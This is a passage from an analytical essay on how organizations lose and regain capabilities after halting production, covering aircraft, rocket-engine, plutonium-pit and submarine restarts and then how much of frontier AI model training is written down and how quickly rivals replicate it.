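The plant started with one shift and added a second some weeks later. If the improvement had come from the first workers' skill, the second shift should have begun with many more defects and gradually reduced them. Instead, it began at about the defect rate the first shift had already reached. The paper concluded that most of the knowledge gained was by then in the plant's equipment and procedures, where new workers could use it without having learned it themselves.

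This suggests that a company could halt a program, lose most of its assembly workers, and still restart near its old productivity, provided it had kept the plant and tools in place and recorded the changes it had made. However, the second shift joined a running factory, where the first shift was still working and the supervisors and engineers who had solved the early problems could answer questions. After a long halt, new workers might have nobody to ask.

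Car assembly also suits this kind of learning unusually well. A worker repeats a short task many times a day, so a fault in the tool or the instructions shows up quickly and an engineer can correct it for everyone. On the L-1011, a worker might not repeat a task for weeks. Warheads and Moon rockets are much more like the L-1011 in this respect, so a restart team would be unwise to count on the car plant's result.

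Organizations can lose the knowledge their people hold when those people leave or stop practising. Brachet and David (2011), in *On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, tried to separate these two causes using records from ambulance companies and their staff. They found that the companies lost knowledge, partly because of a sizable decay in skill. A company that keeps its experts on the payroll during a halt will still lose some of their skill unless it gives them similar work.

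### What a cost curve leaves out

All these factory studies measure how much more expensive a product became, not whether an organization lost the ability to make it. The model cannot represent that loss of ability, because any remaining experience, however small, gives a finite cost. In the illustrative example, the factory with an r of 0.75 has lost 99.9% of its experience but can still build the product with nine times the labour.

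In 2007 Y-12's process for making Fogbank removed a necessary impurity, so spending nine times as many hours on each batch would still have produced bad material. A cost curve describes a gradual loss of efficiency and does not account for a single missing fact that stops production altogether.

The factories in these studies also kept working. Lockheed's output fell to four aircraft a year, but production did not stop and restart, so the figures for a two-year halt extend the formula beyond what Benkard observed. A constant r may describe a real halt poorly, because a company usually loses many of its people in the first few months and its machines all at once when it scraps them, while its drawings may survive for decades. Programs that did stop and restart are better evidence about the effects of a halt.

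Benkard mentions that Lockheed twice moved production of another aircraft, the P-3 naval patrol plane, to a different site. The move in the middle of a production run had a disastrous effect on the program, while the move between two runs had very little effect. He gives no figures, and the two moves may have differed in other ways. But the anecdote suggests that interrupting people in the middle of their work can do more harm than changing the plant while they are not working. This gives some reason to doubt r, which does not distinguish between the two.

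### When a research team loses its members

Research teams rarely make the same thing twice, so the usual learning curves can't be plotted for them. Economists have instead studied what happens to researchers who suddenly lose colleagues.

In *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (2018), Xavier Jaravel, Neviana Petkova and Alex Bell studied how losing a collaborator affects inventors. They linked American patents from 1996 to 2012 with tax records, identified inventors who had died early, and compared the surviving co-inventors with similar inventors who had not lost a colleague. Deaths are more useful here than ordinary separations, which may happen because the work is going badly and would then look more harmful than they were.

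Eight years after a death, the survivors' earnings were 4% lower than they would otherwise have been, and their patent output, weighted by how often later patents cited it, was 15% lower. The effect came from close-knit teams, and it seemed to arise mostly because collaborators become more valuable to one another the longer they work together. The researchers found that neither disruption at the employer nor the survivor's loss of useful contacts was the main cause.

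The survivors kept their own skills and could look for new partners, but after eight years they had still not caught up. A halt that breaks up a team is worse in one way than the death of one member, because all the members lose each other at once. But it is less final, since whoever restarts the program can try to hire several of them together.

Fabian Waldinger's *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016) compared how losing scientists and losing buildings affected the later research of university science departments in Germany and Austria. From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists and others it considered politically unreliable, and during the war Allied bombing destroyed many university buildings. Some departments lost many of their scientists and others lost none. Bomb damage also varied, so Waldinger could use the differences between departments to estimate the effect of each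 kind of loss.

When a department lost 10% of its scientists, its output fell by 0.2 standard deviations, a measure of how widely departments normally differ, and the reduction was still visible in 1980. Losing 10% of its buildings reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the effect did not last. The departments that lost their most eminent scientists suffered most, because such people attract other good scientists and the departments struggled to find equally good successors.

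This is almost the opposite of the car plant, where the people were replaceable and the plant held most of the knowledge. The difference probably lies in the work, since an engineer can build the solution to an assembly problem into a tool, but a department has no similar way to preserve a scientist's sense of which question to try next. The buildings in Waldinger's study were also easier to replace than the special equipment for a Saturn V, so the study does not show that physical losses are harmless everywhere.

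The departments kept doing science throughout, but they failed to recover their former standing relative to other departments. Many of the dismissed scientists continued their research abroad, so a department could remain weakened for half a century while its field as a whole lost much less.

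## What it took to restart programs after a gap

Unlike the L-1011 line, some American military production lines closed completely and later reopened. In the early 1990s the research organization RAND collected the records it could find on these lines. The Cold War had just ended, and the Defense Department expected to shut many lines and wanted to know whether it could reopen them.

### Aircraft lines that reopened

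*Reconstituting a Production Capability* (Birkler, Large and colleagues, 1993) has data on 11 programs, nearly all of them aircraft or helicopters. Seven had stopped and restarted. For the other four, the manufacturer had only planned or proposed a restart.

Restarted production lines for major aircraft typically delivered their first aircraft about three years after the restart contract, a year or two sooner than the original programs had. The one-time work of design, tooling and setting up the line took about a tenth of the original labour. The labour figure comes from only two aircraft, the C-5 transport and the S-3 submarine hunter, and for the S-3 it is based on the makers' proposals.

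The first aircraft built after a restart took about half the production labour of the very first one. Restarting therefore took less labour than starting a new program, but the original line had become far more efficient by the time it closed. On average, the first restarted aircraft needed as much production labour as roughly the eleventh of the original run. If a factory with a 20% learning curve had built 100 aircraft before closing and restarted at the labour level of its tenth, its first restarted aircraft would need a little over twice the labour of the last one built before the closure.

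A restart can be cheap compared with a new program even after a heavy loss of skill, and most of Birkler and colleagues' figures make that comparison. The extra cost over continued operation is harder to find in their data. Their best example is the AH-1G, an Army helicopter. The manufacturer built 838, stopped for 13 months and then built 244 more, which cost an average of 23.9% more than the Army estimated they would have cost without the break.

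The length of the gap did not help to predict the labour needed for each restarted aircraft, although it did help once one-time costs were included. Manufacturers at a RAND workshop agreed that a factory loses whatever it is going to lose in the first year or two. Benkard's estimate for Lockheed implies a slower loss that would continue beyond two years. An Air Force model from 1957 assumed that all learning was lost after four years, but Lockheed found that some survived even a ten-year gap, as long as the approach to tooling stayed the same.

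Much of what survives a halted program is equipment. When the government stopped the B-1 bomber program, the manufacturer, Rockwell, spent about $10 million of its own money storing special tools. It later estimated that this had saved about $1 billion on the B-1B, the version that went into production. Rockwell had an interest in making its foresight look good, but even if the estimate was several times too high, the savings would have far exceeded the cost of storage.

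The contractors helped RAND draw up a list of 40 things worth keeping when a production line closes. They considered 26 of them essential. Only three of those were expensive to store, namely the fabrication and assembly tools, the master gauges and any machine tools unique to the product. The rest was mostly paper and data. One company had a team of 50 to 75 people preparing for a possible restart, and another 25 who followed the last unit down the line. They noted every difference between the plans and what workers actually did, filmed the critical operations and asked the production workers what they would pass on to their successors.

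Few companies had done anything like this. A contractor has little reason to pay to store bulky tools it may never use again. Some contractors had a reason to get rid of them, because a production line that could reopen might compete with their next product.

RAND heard a less encouraging account from Army ammunition plants, which routinely stop and restart production lines. For one 16-inch shell, last made in the 1950s, they could not find anyone who had run the line. Idle machines broke down even when staff had maintained them, and suppliers had gone out of business. When a plant had changed its process under a temporary waiver instead of a formal engineering change, the records might not show it, so a new team could follow the official documents exactly and still make the wrong product.

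### The space shuttle's engine

Restarting production of the RS-25, the shuttle's main engine, should have been relatively easy. The engine had flown on 135 missions and been through about 3,000 ground tests. Its maker was still in business, and NASA kept 16 flight engines when the shuttle retired in 2011. Each Space Launch System (SLS) rocket uses four engines and throws them away, so these were enough for four flights. In November 2015, about four years after the last shuttle flight, NASA hired Aerojet Rocketdyne, the successor to the company that built the F-1, to start making more.

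The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Management of the Space Launch System Booster and Engine Contracts* (2023) examined the effort to restart engine production. The contract had grown from $1.2 billion to $3.6 billion, but three-quarters of the increase, $1.8 billion, was for 18 engines NASA had ordered on top of the original six. By October 2022, setting up the production line and developing and testing the new engine had cost $102 million more than planned, about 8% of the original contract, and the work was 17 months late. The auditors expected both the overrun and the delay to grow.

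NASA also had trouble adapting the leftover engines for the new rocket. It spent $581 million on the work, $238 million more than planned, and only five of the 16 engines were ready when the contract ended in 2020. The controller, the computer that runs the engine, caused much of the difficulty. Its electronic parts were no longer sold, and it was incompatible with the new rocket's systems. Aerojet Rocketdyne thought it could rework a controller designed for another engine, then found that it had to develop a new one.

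Keeping every drawing and every skilled worker from the shuttle program would not have prevented this problem, because the electronics industry had moved on to other products.

The solid boosters had a different problem. Their insulation on the shuttle had contained asbestos, which is dangerous to workers, so Northrop Grumman had to use a new material, and this caused problems during manufacturing. According to NASA officials, the redesign took two years and hundreds of tests, added $365 million to the cost and delayed the boosters by a year. As with Fogbank, a change made for good reasons caused problems with a product that had worked for decades.

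NASA and its Office of Inspector General disagreed about how to pay for the 18 extra engines. The Inspector General's office thought the design was established enough for NASA to have bought them at a fixed price. NASA preferred to pay the contractor's costs plus a fee, because nobody had yet built any of the new engines. It had concluded that the work of restarting the production lines made this the better approach, SpaceNews reported. If NASA was right, using shuttle hardware would not make costs predictable, although that had been one of the attractions of the SLS.

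The first new engine went onto a test stand in Mississippi in February 2025, according to NASA. It fired successfully that June, more than nine and a half years after the contract. L3Harris, which by then owned the engine maker, said the test showed it had managed to "replicate the RS-25's performance and reliability" (L3Harris (2025)). A second engine passed a 500-second test later that year.

The long wait is weak evidence of how hard the engine was to make again, because NASA did not need the new engines until the fifth SLS flight, which in 2023 it expected no earlier than 2029. NASASpaceflight's *L3Harris testing brand new RS-25 engines for future Artemis launches* (2025) describes a factory preparing to make four engines a year, enough for one launch. In July 2026 the company was still delivering old shuttle engines for a flight in 2027, according to Joint Forces News' *L3Harris Delivers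 SLS Core Stage Engines for Artemis III* (2026). Because these surviving engines had kept the rocket flying, there was no hurry to replace them.

The claim that the new engines are cheaper is disputed. L3Harris (2025) said that methods such as 3D printing had cut production costs by 30% compared with the shuttle's engines. The auditors had noted in 2023 that NASA's version of this figure applied only from the seventh engine and left out overhead and other costs, which they put at $2.3 billion. NASA could not track what each engine cost. Dividing the full $3.6 billion by 24 engines gives $150 million each, including the cost of the restart. A later audit, the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Transition of the Space Launch System to a Commercial Services Contract*, concluded that the savings so far were not significant.

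### Plutonium pits

The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado made the plutonium cores, or pits, for American warheads until 1989. It never reopened for this work, and the government moved production to Los Alamos, which already had a building and staff for handling plutonium. On 22 April 2003, the laboratory delivered the first pit since 1989 that met the specifications for the stockpile.

Jeanne Ball, who directed the project, wrote in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Nuclear Weapons Journal* (2003) that the work was a loose collection of activities when the laboratory made it a formal project. The staff submitted a plan with a schedule and budget in October 2000, and NNSA approved it six months later.

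The team had to install equipment, write work instructions, qualify each step of the process, and train and certify the operators. It also had to show that its products were consistently right, which it nearly failed to do. In June 2002 the project was three months late and had just failed a quality assurance assessment. Ball admitted that people had concentrated on making pits and solving the interesting technical problems, and had put off the tedious work of building a quality system.

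Los Alamos had many of the country's best plutonium scientists, but they were not used to working like a factory. A research group may be satisfied with one good example, but a weapons plant has to prove that every example matches the specification, and after 1992 it could not use nuclear tests to do so.

The pits made during development had varied, and the assembly team wanted to build extra ones by the standard process for practice and comparison. The plan did not include any, and Ball worried that the project was growing, but she eventually agreed. The extra pits saved enough time in qualifying the process to make up for the project's delay.

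NNSA was trying to remake Fogbank in the same years. Both projects followed a break in production of roughly a decade. The pit team got extra practice, while the Fogbank team got less than planned. Pits were the top priority at Los Alamos, which brought money and people but also constant inspections and briefings. Ball wrote that some valuable experts asked to be reassigned to escape the attention.

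Her account is a manager's view of her own success, published by her employer, so it may give too much credit to teamwork and good planning. But it also reports mistakes she didn't need to mention. She also wrote that "the only way to retain a pit manufacturing capability is to build pits."

Los Alamos planned to deliver six plutonium pits in fiscal year 2004 and to reach ten a year by 2007, serving as a small producer until the government built a larger plant. But the Center for Public Integrity's *Safety problems at a Los Alamos laboratory delay U.S. nuclear warhead testing* (2017) found that the laboratory had made no new pits for the stockpile since 2011. In 2013 the director closed the part of the building where the work took place because the laboratory could not show that it was safe. He expected to reopen it within a year, but four years later it was still not fully working.

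The laboratory had run short of criticality safety engineers, who work out how much plutonium can safely be in one place. Only one junior engineer was still qualified. A new engineer needs a year and a half to qualify and up to five years to become proficient, and few people want the job. In 2016, technicians trying to restart production showed the visiting defense secretary how they made a mock pit.

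The laboratory had to stop making pits after it lost a small group of specialists who made nothing themselves, even though the remaining staff had not forgotten how to make them. This supports Sims's view that weapons knowledge is spread across many specialties. An organization that tries to preserve its know-how by keeping its most famous designers could easily overlook such specialists.

NNSA accepted the first pit for a new warhead, the W87-1, in October 2024, about 13 years after the previous series ended. By then, Congress had required production to reach 80 pits a year by 2030, and NNSA had said it would miss that date. The United States has now restarted pit production twice and is still far from having the factory it wants.

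### The Astute submarine

In Britain, the gap was mainly in design. When the government ordered the first Astute-class submarine in 1997, the shipyard at Barrow-in-Furness was still finishing the last of four Vanguard-class nuclear missile submarines. But the designers had completed their part of the Vanguard work years earlier and many had left, so the yard no longer had enough people to design a new submarine.

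The Astute submarine program fell behind and went well over budget. From 2003, the builder got help from Electric Boat, an American submarine maker in Connecticut. Electric Boat's staff worked on the detailed design, and some of its experienced managers moved to Barrow. HMS Astute entered service in 2010, 13 years after the order.

Barrow's difficulties came partly from the loss of designers, but it was also learning to design submarines on computers, which it had not done for the Vanguard class. The government had also given the contractor responsibilities that government experts used to have, and had cut the number of those experts. As a result, fewer people on either side could see that the design was going wrong. An established team might have struggled with these changes too, though probably less.

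The United States considered taking the same risk in the 1990s. After defence officials became concerned that the submarine industry might be hard to rebuild, *The U.S. Submarine Production Base* (Birkler, Schank and colleagues, 1994) compared stopping production and restarting it later with continuing to build slowly. American yards kept building submarines, so a decade later Electric Boat had people it could lend to Barrow. Britain had let its own design team shrink, and Barrow could get this help only because a close ally still had a good one.

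### The cases side by side

| Program | Gap | What survived | What had to be relearned or replaced | Time and cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military aircraft lines | Varied; 13 months for the AH-1G | The makers, most drawings, some tools, and aircraft in service | Speed and skill on the line | About three years to the first delivery; one-time labour about a tenth of the original | Seven programs restarted |
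| RS-25 engine | About 4 years from the last shuttle flight to the restart contract | The maker, the design and 16 engines | The production line, the controller and some manufacturing methods | Nearly ten years to the first test; $102 million and 17 months over plan by late 2022 | Two new engines tested by the end of 2025 |
| Plutonium pits | 14 years | A plutonium laboratory at another site | The process, the operators' skill and a quality system | Two and a half years from the formal plan | A usable pit in 2003, then another break after 2011 |
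| Astute submarine | Several years between designs | The shipyard and submarines in service | Detailed design and its management | 13 years from order to service; well over budget | In service, with American help |
| Fogbank | About 10 years before the decision to restart | Some records and a small pilot plant | The process, including an impurity nobody had noticed | Eight years to usable material; $69 million over plan | Usable material in 2008 |
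| Saturn V | No restart since production ended around 1970 | Most drawings and three rockets | Tools, welding skills and suppliers | $315 million estimated for the engine line alone (1991 dollars) | A different rocket |

The table does not show a simple relationship between the length of a gap and the difficulty of the restart. The longest gap that ended in a restart, for pits, was followed by one of the quicker recoveries. The RS-25 had the shortest of the long gaps and took the longest to produce anything. But the rows measure different things, so ranking them would be unwise. The two and a half years for pits leave out the work done before the formal plan, and the 13 years for Astute include building a large submarine, which takes several years even when everything goes well.

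### What such cases can prove

A reader who knew only the famous cases would think that restarts usually go badly, because Fogbank and the Saturn V are famous for what went wrong or seemed to. People repeat the story of the lost Saturn V blueprints but rarely mention that Rocketdyne began making the Delta rocket's engines again after a 21-year break.

RAND's sample of aircraft programs has roughly the opposite bias. A government restarts a line when it wants more of the aircraft and thinks it can get them at a reasonable price. Lines that looked hopeless never entered the sample, because the government bought something else. Four of the 11 programs were only plans or proposals, which contractors had reason to make attractive, and the S-3 figures are among the most favourable. Typical restarts probably fall somewhere between the two groups, but nobody has the complete list of halted programs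 needed to calculate where.

Every restart team also had an advantage over the original team because it knew that the product was possible. It did not have to explore designs that would fail, and its managers could keep funding the work through a bad year with some confidence that it would succeed. Restarts should therefore be faster than original programs even if every skilled worker has left, so the year or two that aircraft makers saved is not evidence that their tacit knowledge survived.

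The costs are just as hard to interpret, because much of the trouble in these cases came from new safety rules, poor management or parts that were no longer sold. The NASA Office of Inspector General found about $6 billion of cost increases across the four SLS booster and engine contracts. It blamed added work, badly defined requirements, understaffed contract offices and overlapping development and production. The $102 million overrun on restarting the engine line is less than 2% of that amount. NASA rated its contractor "very good" for the adapted engines although the company had finished fewer than a third of them, which is unlikely to have encouraged it to control costs.

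The effect of forgetting can't be isolated by subtracting these other problems, because a halt makes some of them worse. A restart team has to make many changes at once, as Y-12 did with Fogbank. Managers and the officials responsible for supervising them also lose practice.

A single case can show that something is possible. Plutonium pit production shows that an organization can regain a demanding capability after 14 years, at a different site, and Fogbank shows that records and a willing staff may not be enough. The cases can't show how often restarts fail, or what fraction of a restart's cost a better archive would have saved.

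### Where restarts were cheap

The most important thing the cheaper restarts have in common seems to be that the manufacturer had kept doing related work. Lockheed made spare parts for the C-5 and maintained it throughout the break, so its engineers still dealt with the aircraft's problems and its suppliers still had orders. For this reason, Birkler and colleagues recommended that the original maker of a weapon also be hired to overhaul it. Fogbank's makers had no such work, because no customer needed a little more of the material each year.

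Keeping the special tools and changing the product as little as possible also helped. The U-2 spy plane went back into production without significant changes. The RS-25's problems began largely where the new engine or its rocket differed from the old. Restart teams cannot always avoid changes, however, as with the asbestos in the boosters.

A large order spreads the cost of the restart over more units, as it would have for the F-1A, and a steady order preserves the capability afterwards. Los Alamos succeeded in 2003, but its plan for a handful of pits a year provided too little work to protect the whole operation when one group of specialists shrank.

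Practice before the deadline cost little money in every case where a team got it. The clearest examples are the extra pits at Los Alamos, where a team got practice, and the neglected pilot plant at Y-12, where a team went without it. Practice is the only condition managers can still create after a halt, when it is too late to save the tools or keep the staff.

These conditions tend to occur together, so it is hard to say how much each contributes. A weapon that the armed forces value stays in service and needs spare parts, so its maker keeps the people and the tools. Birkler and colleagues warned that their results might not hold if a whole industry declined and a generation of skilled workers dispersed. They had no data on restarts without the original manufacturer. They thought such a restart would be possible but declined to estimate how long it would take or what it would cost.

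## How much of building a frontier AI model is written down

A company that stopped building frontier AI would probably leave better records than Y-12 or the makers of the Saturn V did. Its engineers do nearly all their work on computers, which routinely store the code, settings and measurements from each training run. Researchers have also published enough for people outside the leading companies to build quite capable models. Yet those companies have offered individual researchers tens of millions of dollars, which suggests that people can't learn the work from papers alone.

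### What outsiders can read about each step

How much an outsider can learn about a model depends on who built it. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) divides existing models into three tiers. Customers can use closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, only through services that the company controls. The makers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and Kimi, publish the weights but withhold some of their data and methods. A few groups publish the weights, the data and the full training recipe. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) does this for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory.

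Developers start by gathering text from web pages, scientific papers, code and other sources. They remove duplicates and low-quality text, then decide how much of each kind to use. The Olmo team published about 9 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of cleaned text, the mix of roughly 6 trillion tokens it prepared for training, and the programs it used to clean the text. Leading companies publish nothing comparable.

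Developers also choose an architecture, the arrangement of calculations that turns an input into an output. Nearly all large language models use a version of the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, and the Olmo and OPEN-1B teams describe the changes they made to it. A developer then decides how large to make the model and how much data to use, given the computing power it can afford. OpenAI gave these figures for GPT-3 in 2020 but withheld them for GPT-4 in 2023. The research group Epoch AI labels its estimate of the computation used to train GPT-5 "speculative" and gives no estimate for most of the closed models of 2026.

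In the main training run, the model learns to predict the next token. Nvidia and others have released software for spreading this training over many chips. The Olmo team has also published its settings, logs and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Leading companies mostly keep secret how they manage their much larger runs.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and a program strengthens whatever led to good answers. Developers use it to make reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The Olmo team published its problems, code and settings for this stage too. But Ettinger and colleagues write that the theory is less developed for this step, so they had to run several experiments to find good settings.

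Teams evaluate models throughout development to learn which of two experiments worked better. Many tests are public, but small models do no better than chance on many of them, and random variation can hide a real improvement. The Olmo team grouped its tests using 23,000 scores from 70 models, then moved a few between groups by hand and dropped some that were too noisy. Companies also have internal tests, which they keep secret partly to keep the answers out of training data.

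Somebody also has to run the computing cluster. Meta has described how it does this, including checking the health of its machines every five minutes. Lockwood points out in *Revisiting reliability in large-scale machine learning research clusters* that running a cluster is easier for Meta because its researchers and facilities staff work for the same company. A laboratory that rents its computers depends on a supplier for part of this know-how.

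### Secret knowledge and tacit knowledge

Much of what outsiders lack is secret but not tacit. A company's data mixture, for example, is written in a file, and a company that kept the file could reopen it after a halt. Tacit knowledge need not be secret, but the company loses it when the staff leave.

When a rival falls behind, an outsider usually can't tell which kind of knowledge it lacked. Ben Cottier came close to separating the kinds in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a Rethink Priorities study of how other developers reproduced GPT-3. He estimated that if OpenAI had published its training code, EleutherAI, a collective of independent researchers, would have finished its own large model about two months sooner. He estimated that Meta would have finished only about two weeks sooner, because it had a larger and more experienced team.

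These are one researcher's guesses, and his estimate for EleutherAI ranges from one to six months. But they suggest that learning a secret helps a team less if it has the skill to work the secret out itself. Livermore's first weapons designers, by contrast, could read Los Alamos's documents but had little experience to help them interpret what they read.

### Meta's logbook of a training run

In 2022 Meta published the logbook its engineers had kept while training OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion weights intended to match GPT-3. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of European models, still described the release of complete logbooks as rare and cited Meta's as an example.

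In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) mostly followed the model size and settings that OpenAI had published, but running the program on 992 chips took more than these settings. Hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts in two months, and the team took more than 100 machines out of service. Lockwood, in *OPT-175B*, calculated that the job ran only 52% to 59% of the time.

Problems with the learning itself reveal more about know-how than broken hardware, which even a perfect team would have had to replace. Engineers track the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text and should fall during training. It shot up several times, and the team learned to go back to an earlier checkpoint and continue with a lower learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights.

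The engineers also had to decide which checkpoint to go back to. They noticed that the loss tended to shoot up when two other measurements went wrong, so they looked for a point where one was still healthy and the other would soon start to fall. Among other remedies, they tried a simpler training method, but abandoned it when the model soon stopped improving.

OpenAI's paper contained none of this, but Meta's contains much of it, so the logbook turned some tacit knowledge into text. Zhang and colleagues found that a tighter limit on the size of each adjustment made training more stable. However, *BLOOM* (2022), which describes a model of about the same size built by a large international group, reports that the team tried the same limit on a 104-billion-weight version and did not find it helpful. An engineer who has read both papers knows that the limit is worth trying, but she still has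 to test whether it works on her model.

Small experiments can't settle every question about a large training run in advance. The engineering conference @Scale lists a talk on OPT-175B that covered the limits of applying small-scale results to a large run. If problems appear only at full size, only people who have worked on a full-size run will have seen them, and few organizations can afford one.

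The finished model roughly matched GPT-3 on ten tests and did worse on three. On one of those three, Meta's team could not reproduce OpenAI's published score even when it tested GPT-3 itself. The two companies had presumably run the test differently, because the paper left out details of how the model was scored.

### What the newer reports add

The Olmo team wrote down far more than Meta did. It gives the time spent on each stage, including the days lost to crashes, and anyone can download the data and the code. The team's largest model, with 32 billion weights, took about 56 days on 1,024 chips, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour.

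The recipe still doesn't fully explain how to choose a learning rate. Anyone can copy the rate used for the 32-billion-weight model, but someone building a model of a different size would need to choose a new one. The 32-billion-weight model's rate is higher than that of the team's 7-billion-weight model, which Ettinger and colleagues call unintuitive, although they note that other settings partly compensate. For some stages, the team tried several rates and compared the results. In one stage, it trained four versions side by side for 36 hours.

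Trying several settings works well when each trial takes little computing. The largest Olmo model took about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations by a common rule of thumb (six operations per weight per token), roughly a sixtieth of Epoch's speculative figure for GPT-5. At that scale a team can't keep repeating the main run until it works, so a good first guess matters much more. Rethink Priorities described the same tradeoff between money and skill for GPT-3. A developer with about $10 million for computing could have managed with around four people who had two years' full-time experience between them, but one with only about $2 million would have needed the staff and hardware of the top three to seven laboratories.

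Developers have also built some of the skill into software. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a 480-chip run that had hardware trouble almost every week and in which one failed chip stopped the whole job. The team kept four spare machines ready and saved the model often, so it lost little work each time. Foreman, Nichols and colleagues (2026), in *Production Pre-Training at Scale*, assume that something will always be failing. They are working towards software that can recover a single process, a machine or the whole job.

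*OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, a summary of OpenAI's account by the software vendor Weights & Biases, describes a similar experience. A rare fault in a routine for adding numbers produced wrong results without stopping the program, and engineers took a long time to find it. Afterwards, OpenAI had a system that could retrain GPT-4 with far fewer people. As in the car plant, much of what people had learned was now built into the equipment, but the experts were still around to fix whatever it couldn't handle.

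Other knowledge passes through teaching. Argonne National Laboratory's *Pretraining LLMs* (2026), part of a summer course for people who know supercomputers but may be new to language models, promises advice from real runs on what to do and what to avoid. Putting such advice on a slide makes it explicit. But it comes from people who are still doing the work, and Foreman and colleagues say the software and hardware involved are changing rapidly.

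Even with a complete release, someone who follows the recipe exactly will end up with slightly different weights, as Donaghy and colleagues explain. Computers round off after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can slightly change the total, and different chips use different orders. The researchers avoided this for a small model by forcing every type of chip to calculate in the same order, which helps in checking that a developer hasn't secretly added something to the training data. A restart team that wanted the same model could copy its weights file, whereas Fogbank had to be manufactured again.

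The open models nearest the frontier come with less information than Olmo. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's strongest model matches leading closed models on many measures. This is the developer's own claim, but anyone can run the model and check it. Outsiders can't retrace how DeepSeek made the model, because they lack the training data.

### How fast rivals have copied one another

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. DeepMind had a better model seven months later, but Meta took 23 months to produce OPT-175B, the first published success by a team that set out to copy GPT-3. Cottier, who studied these efforts, has since written that he probably would not now class OPT-175B as a successful replication. His study identified nine other similar models, and he was 85% confident that nobody had built one in the first two years without a well-funded company.

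He thought the main obstacle for most developers had been the price of computing, followed by a shortage of people with the right expertise. DeepMind and Google already had the computing and the expertise, but they had not realized how useful such models were or how predictably making them larger would improve them. Someone restarting a halted program would know this from the first day.

Reasoning models spread faster. OpenAI showed its first, o1, in September 2024 but did not explain how it had trained the model. In January 2025 DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, with the weights and a description of the method. By the end of that year, the Olmo team had a fully open one. It scored 78.1% on the 2025 problems from a hard American mathematics competition for high-school students, up from 0.9% for the team's previous model.

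Some of the quick successes of 2025 may be less impressive than they looked. Many researchers practised reinforcement learning on open-weight models whose training data they couldn't inspect. Ettinger and colleagues warn that if the test questions were already in that data, meaningless rewards can raise scores just as much as rewards for correct answers. They published their own data partly to rule this out.

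Copying an old model has also become very cheap. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding members, estimated that GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. In early 2026 he was training models of similar ability for under $100. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes how a self-described poor laboratory built an equivalent of Qwen2-1.5B, a small Chinese model, on consumer graphics cards for less than $5,090.

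Better chips account for part of this. Meta's final training run for OPT-175B cost about $1.7 million, compared with $12 million for GPT-3, and the newer chips it used could be up to six times as efficient. But developers have also learned to do more with the same amount of computation. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, took about a fifth as many training operations as the original GPT-4 and scored 20 points higher on Epoch's general capability index. That improvement came from knowledge, a fair amount of which is public.

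Epoch also keeps the best-known measure of how far copying lags behind the leaders. In May 2026 it found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, a level Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed in November 2025. Epoch had earlier estimated the gap at three months, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes it as slightly wider than in October 2025.

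Other tests give longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, and six to seven months in cyber capabilities. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and concludes that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that some private testers may have run the open models through outside services that made them perform worse. Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open models, objects that Epoch's index tests models in a simple standard setup, without the tools they trained with. A true lag of four to eight months would fit most of this evidence.

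### Why companies pay so much for researchers

AI companies compete hard for individual people, even if rivals can catch up within a year. In June 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A Meta executive replied that the company offered that much for only a few senior roles and that the offers were not simply signing bonuses. That summer the New York Times reported that one 24-year-old researcher had accepted a package worth about $250 million over four years.

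Meta was hiring because it had fallen behind. It had some of the largest computing clusters in the world and had released a series of popular open-weight models, but its Llama 4 models of April 2025 disappointed. A year later, the reorganized team released Muse Spark, which scored 155.1 on Epoch's index, one point below the standard version of GPT-5.4 released the month before. Meta had plenty of chips before and after, so the new people probably made much of the difference. But it was also buying more computers at the time, and one company's recovery isn't enough to separate the effects of the two.

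A comparison between two other companies also suggests that computing power isn't enough. Epoch estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. By Epoch's figures, OpenAI's GPT-5, released a month later, took about an eighth as many but scored slightly higher, at 150.0 against 147.4. Both computation estimates are speculative, and the margins of error on the scores overlap.

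High pay is weaker evidence of tacit knowledge than it appears. When a researcher changes employers, the new employer may be paying for her secrets, her skill or both. Pay also reflects the size of computing budgets. If a company spends $10 billion on computing and one person can make that 1% more productive, she is worth $100 million to it, even if the company could have built a good model without her. Rethink Priorities estimated that in projects like GPT-3 computing cost about 16 times as much as salaries, so developers could pay much more for better people.

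The pay shows that companies in a close race can't quickly get the same advantage from published papers. A team restarting after a pause might not need that advantage if it were content to reach the old frontier a year late.

### Why the lag does not measure a cold restart

DeepSeek, Moonshot (which makes Kimi) and the other followers have never stopped building models. They employ people who trained a large model last year and are training another now, and they can hire from the leaders. A restart team whose members had spent ten years in other jobs would lack that recent experience, so Epoch's four months should not be read as the time it would take to rebuild a lost capability from public knowledge.

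Followers can also learn from the leaders' models through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The 32-billion-weight version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored 13.4% on the mathematics problems of 2025. The same base model scored 56.3% after DeepSeek trained it on R1's written solutions. A restart team could do the same only if it still had a strong model to learn from.

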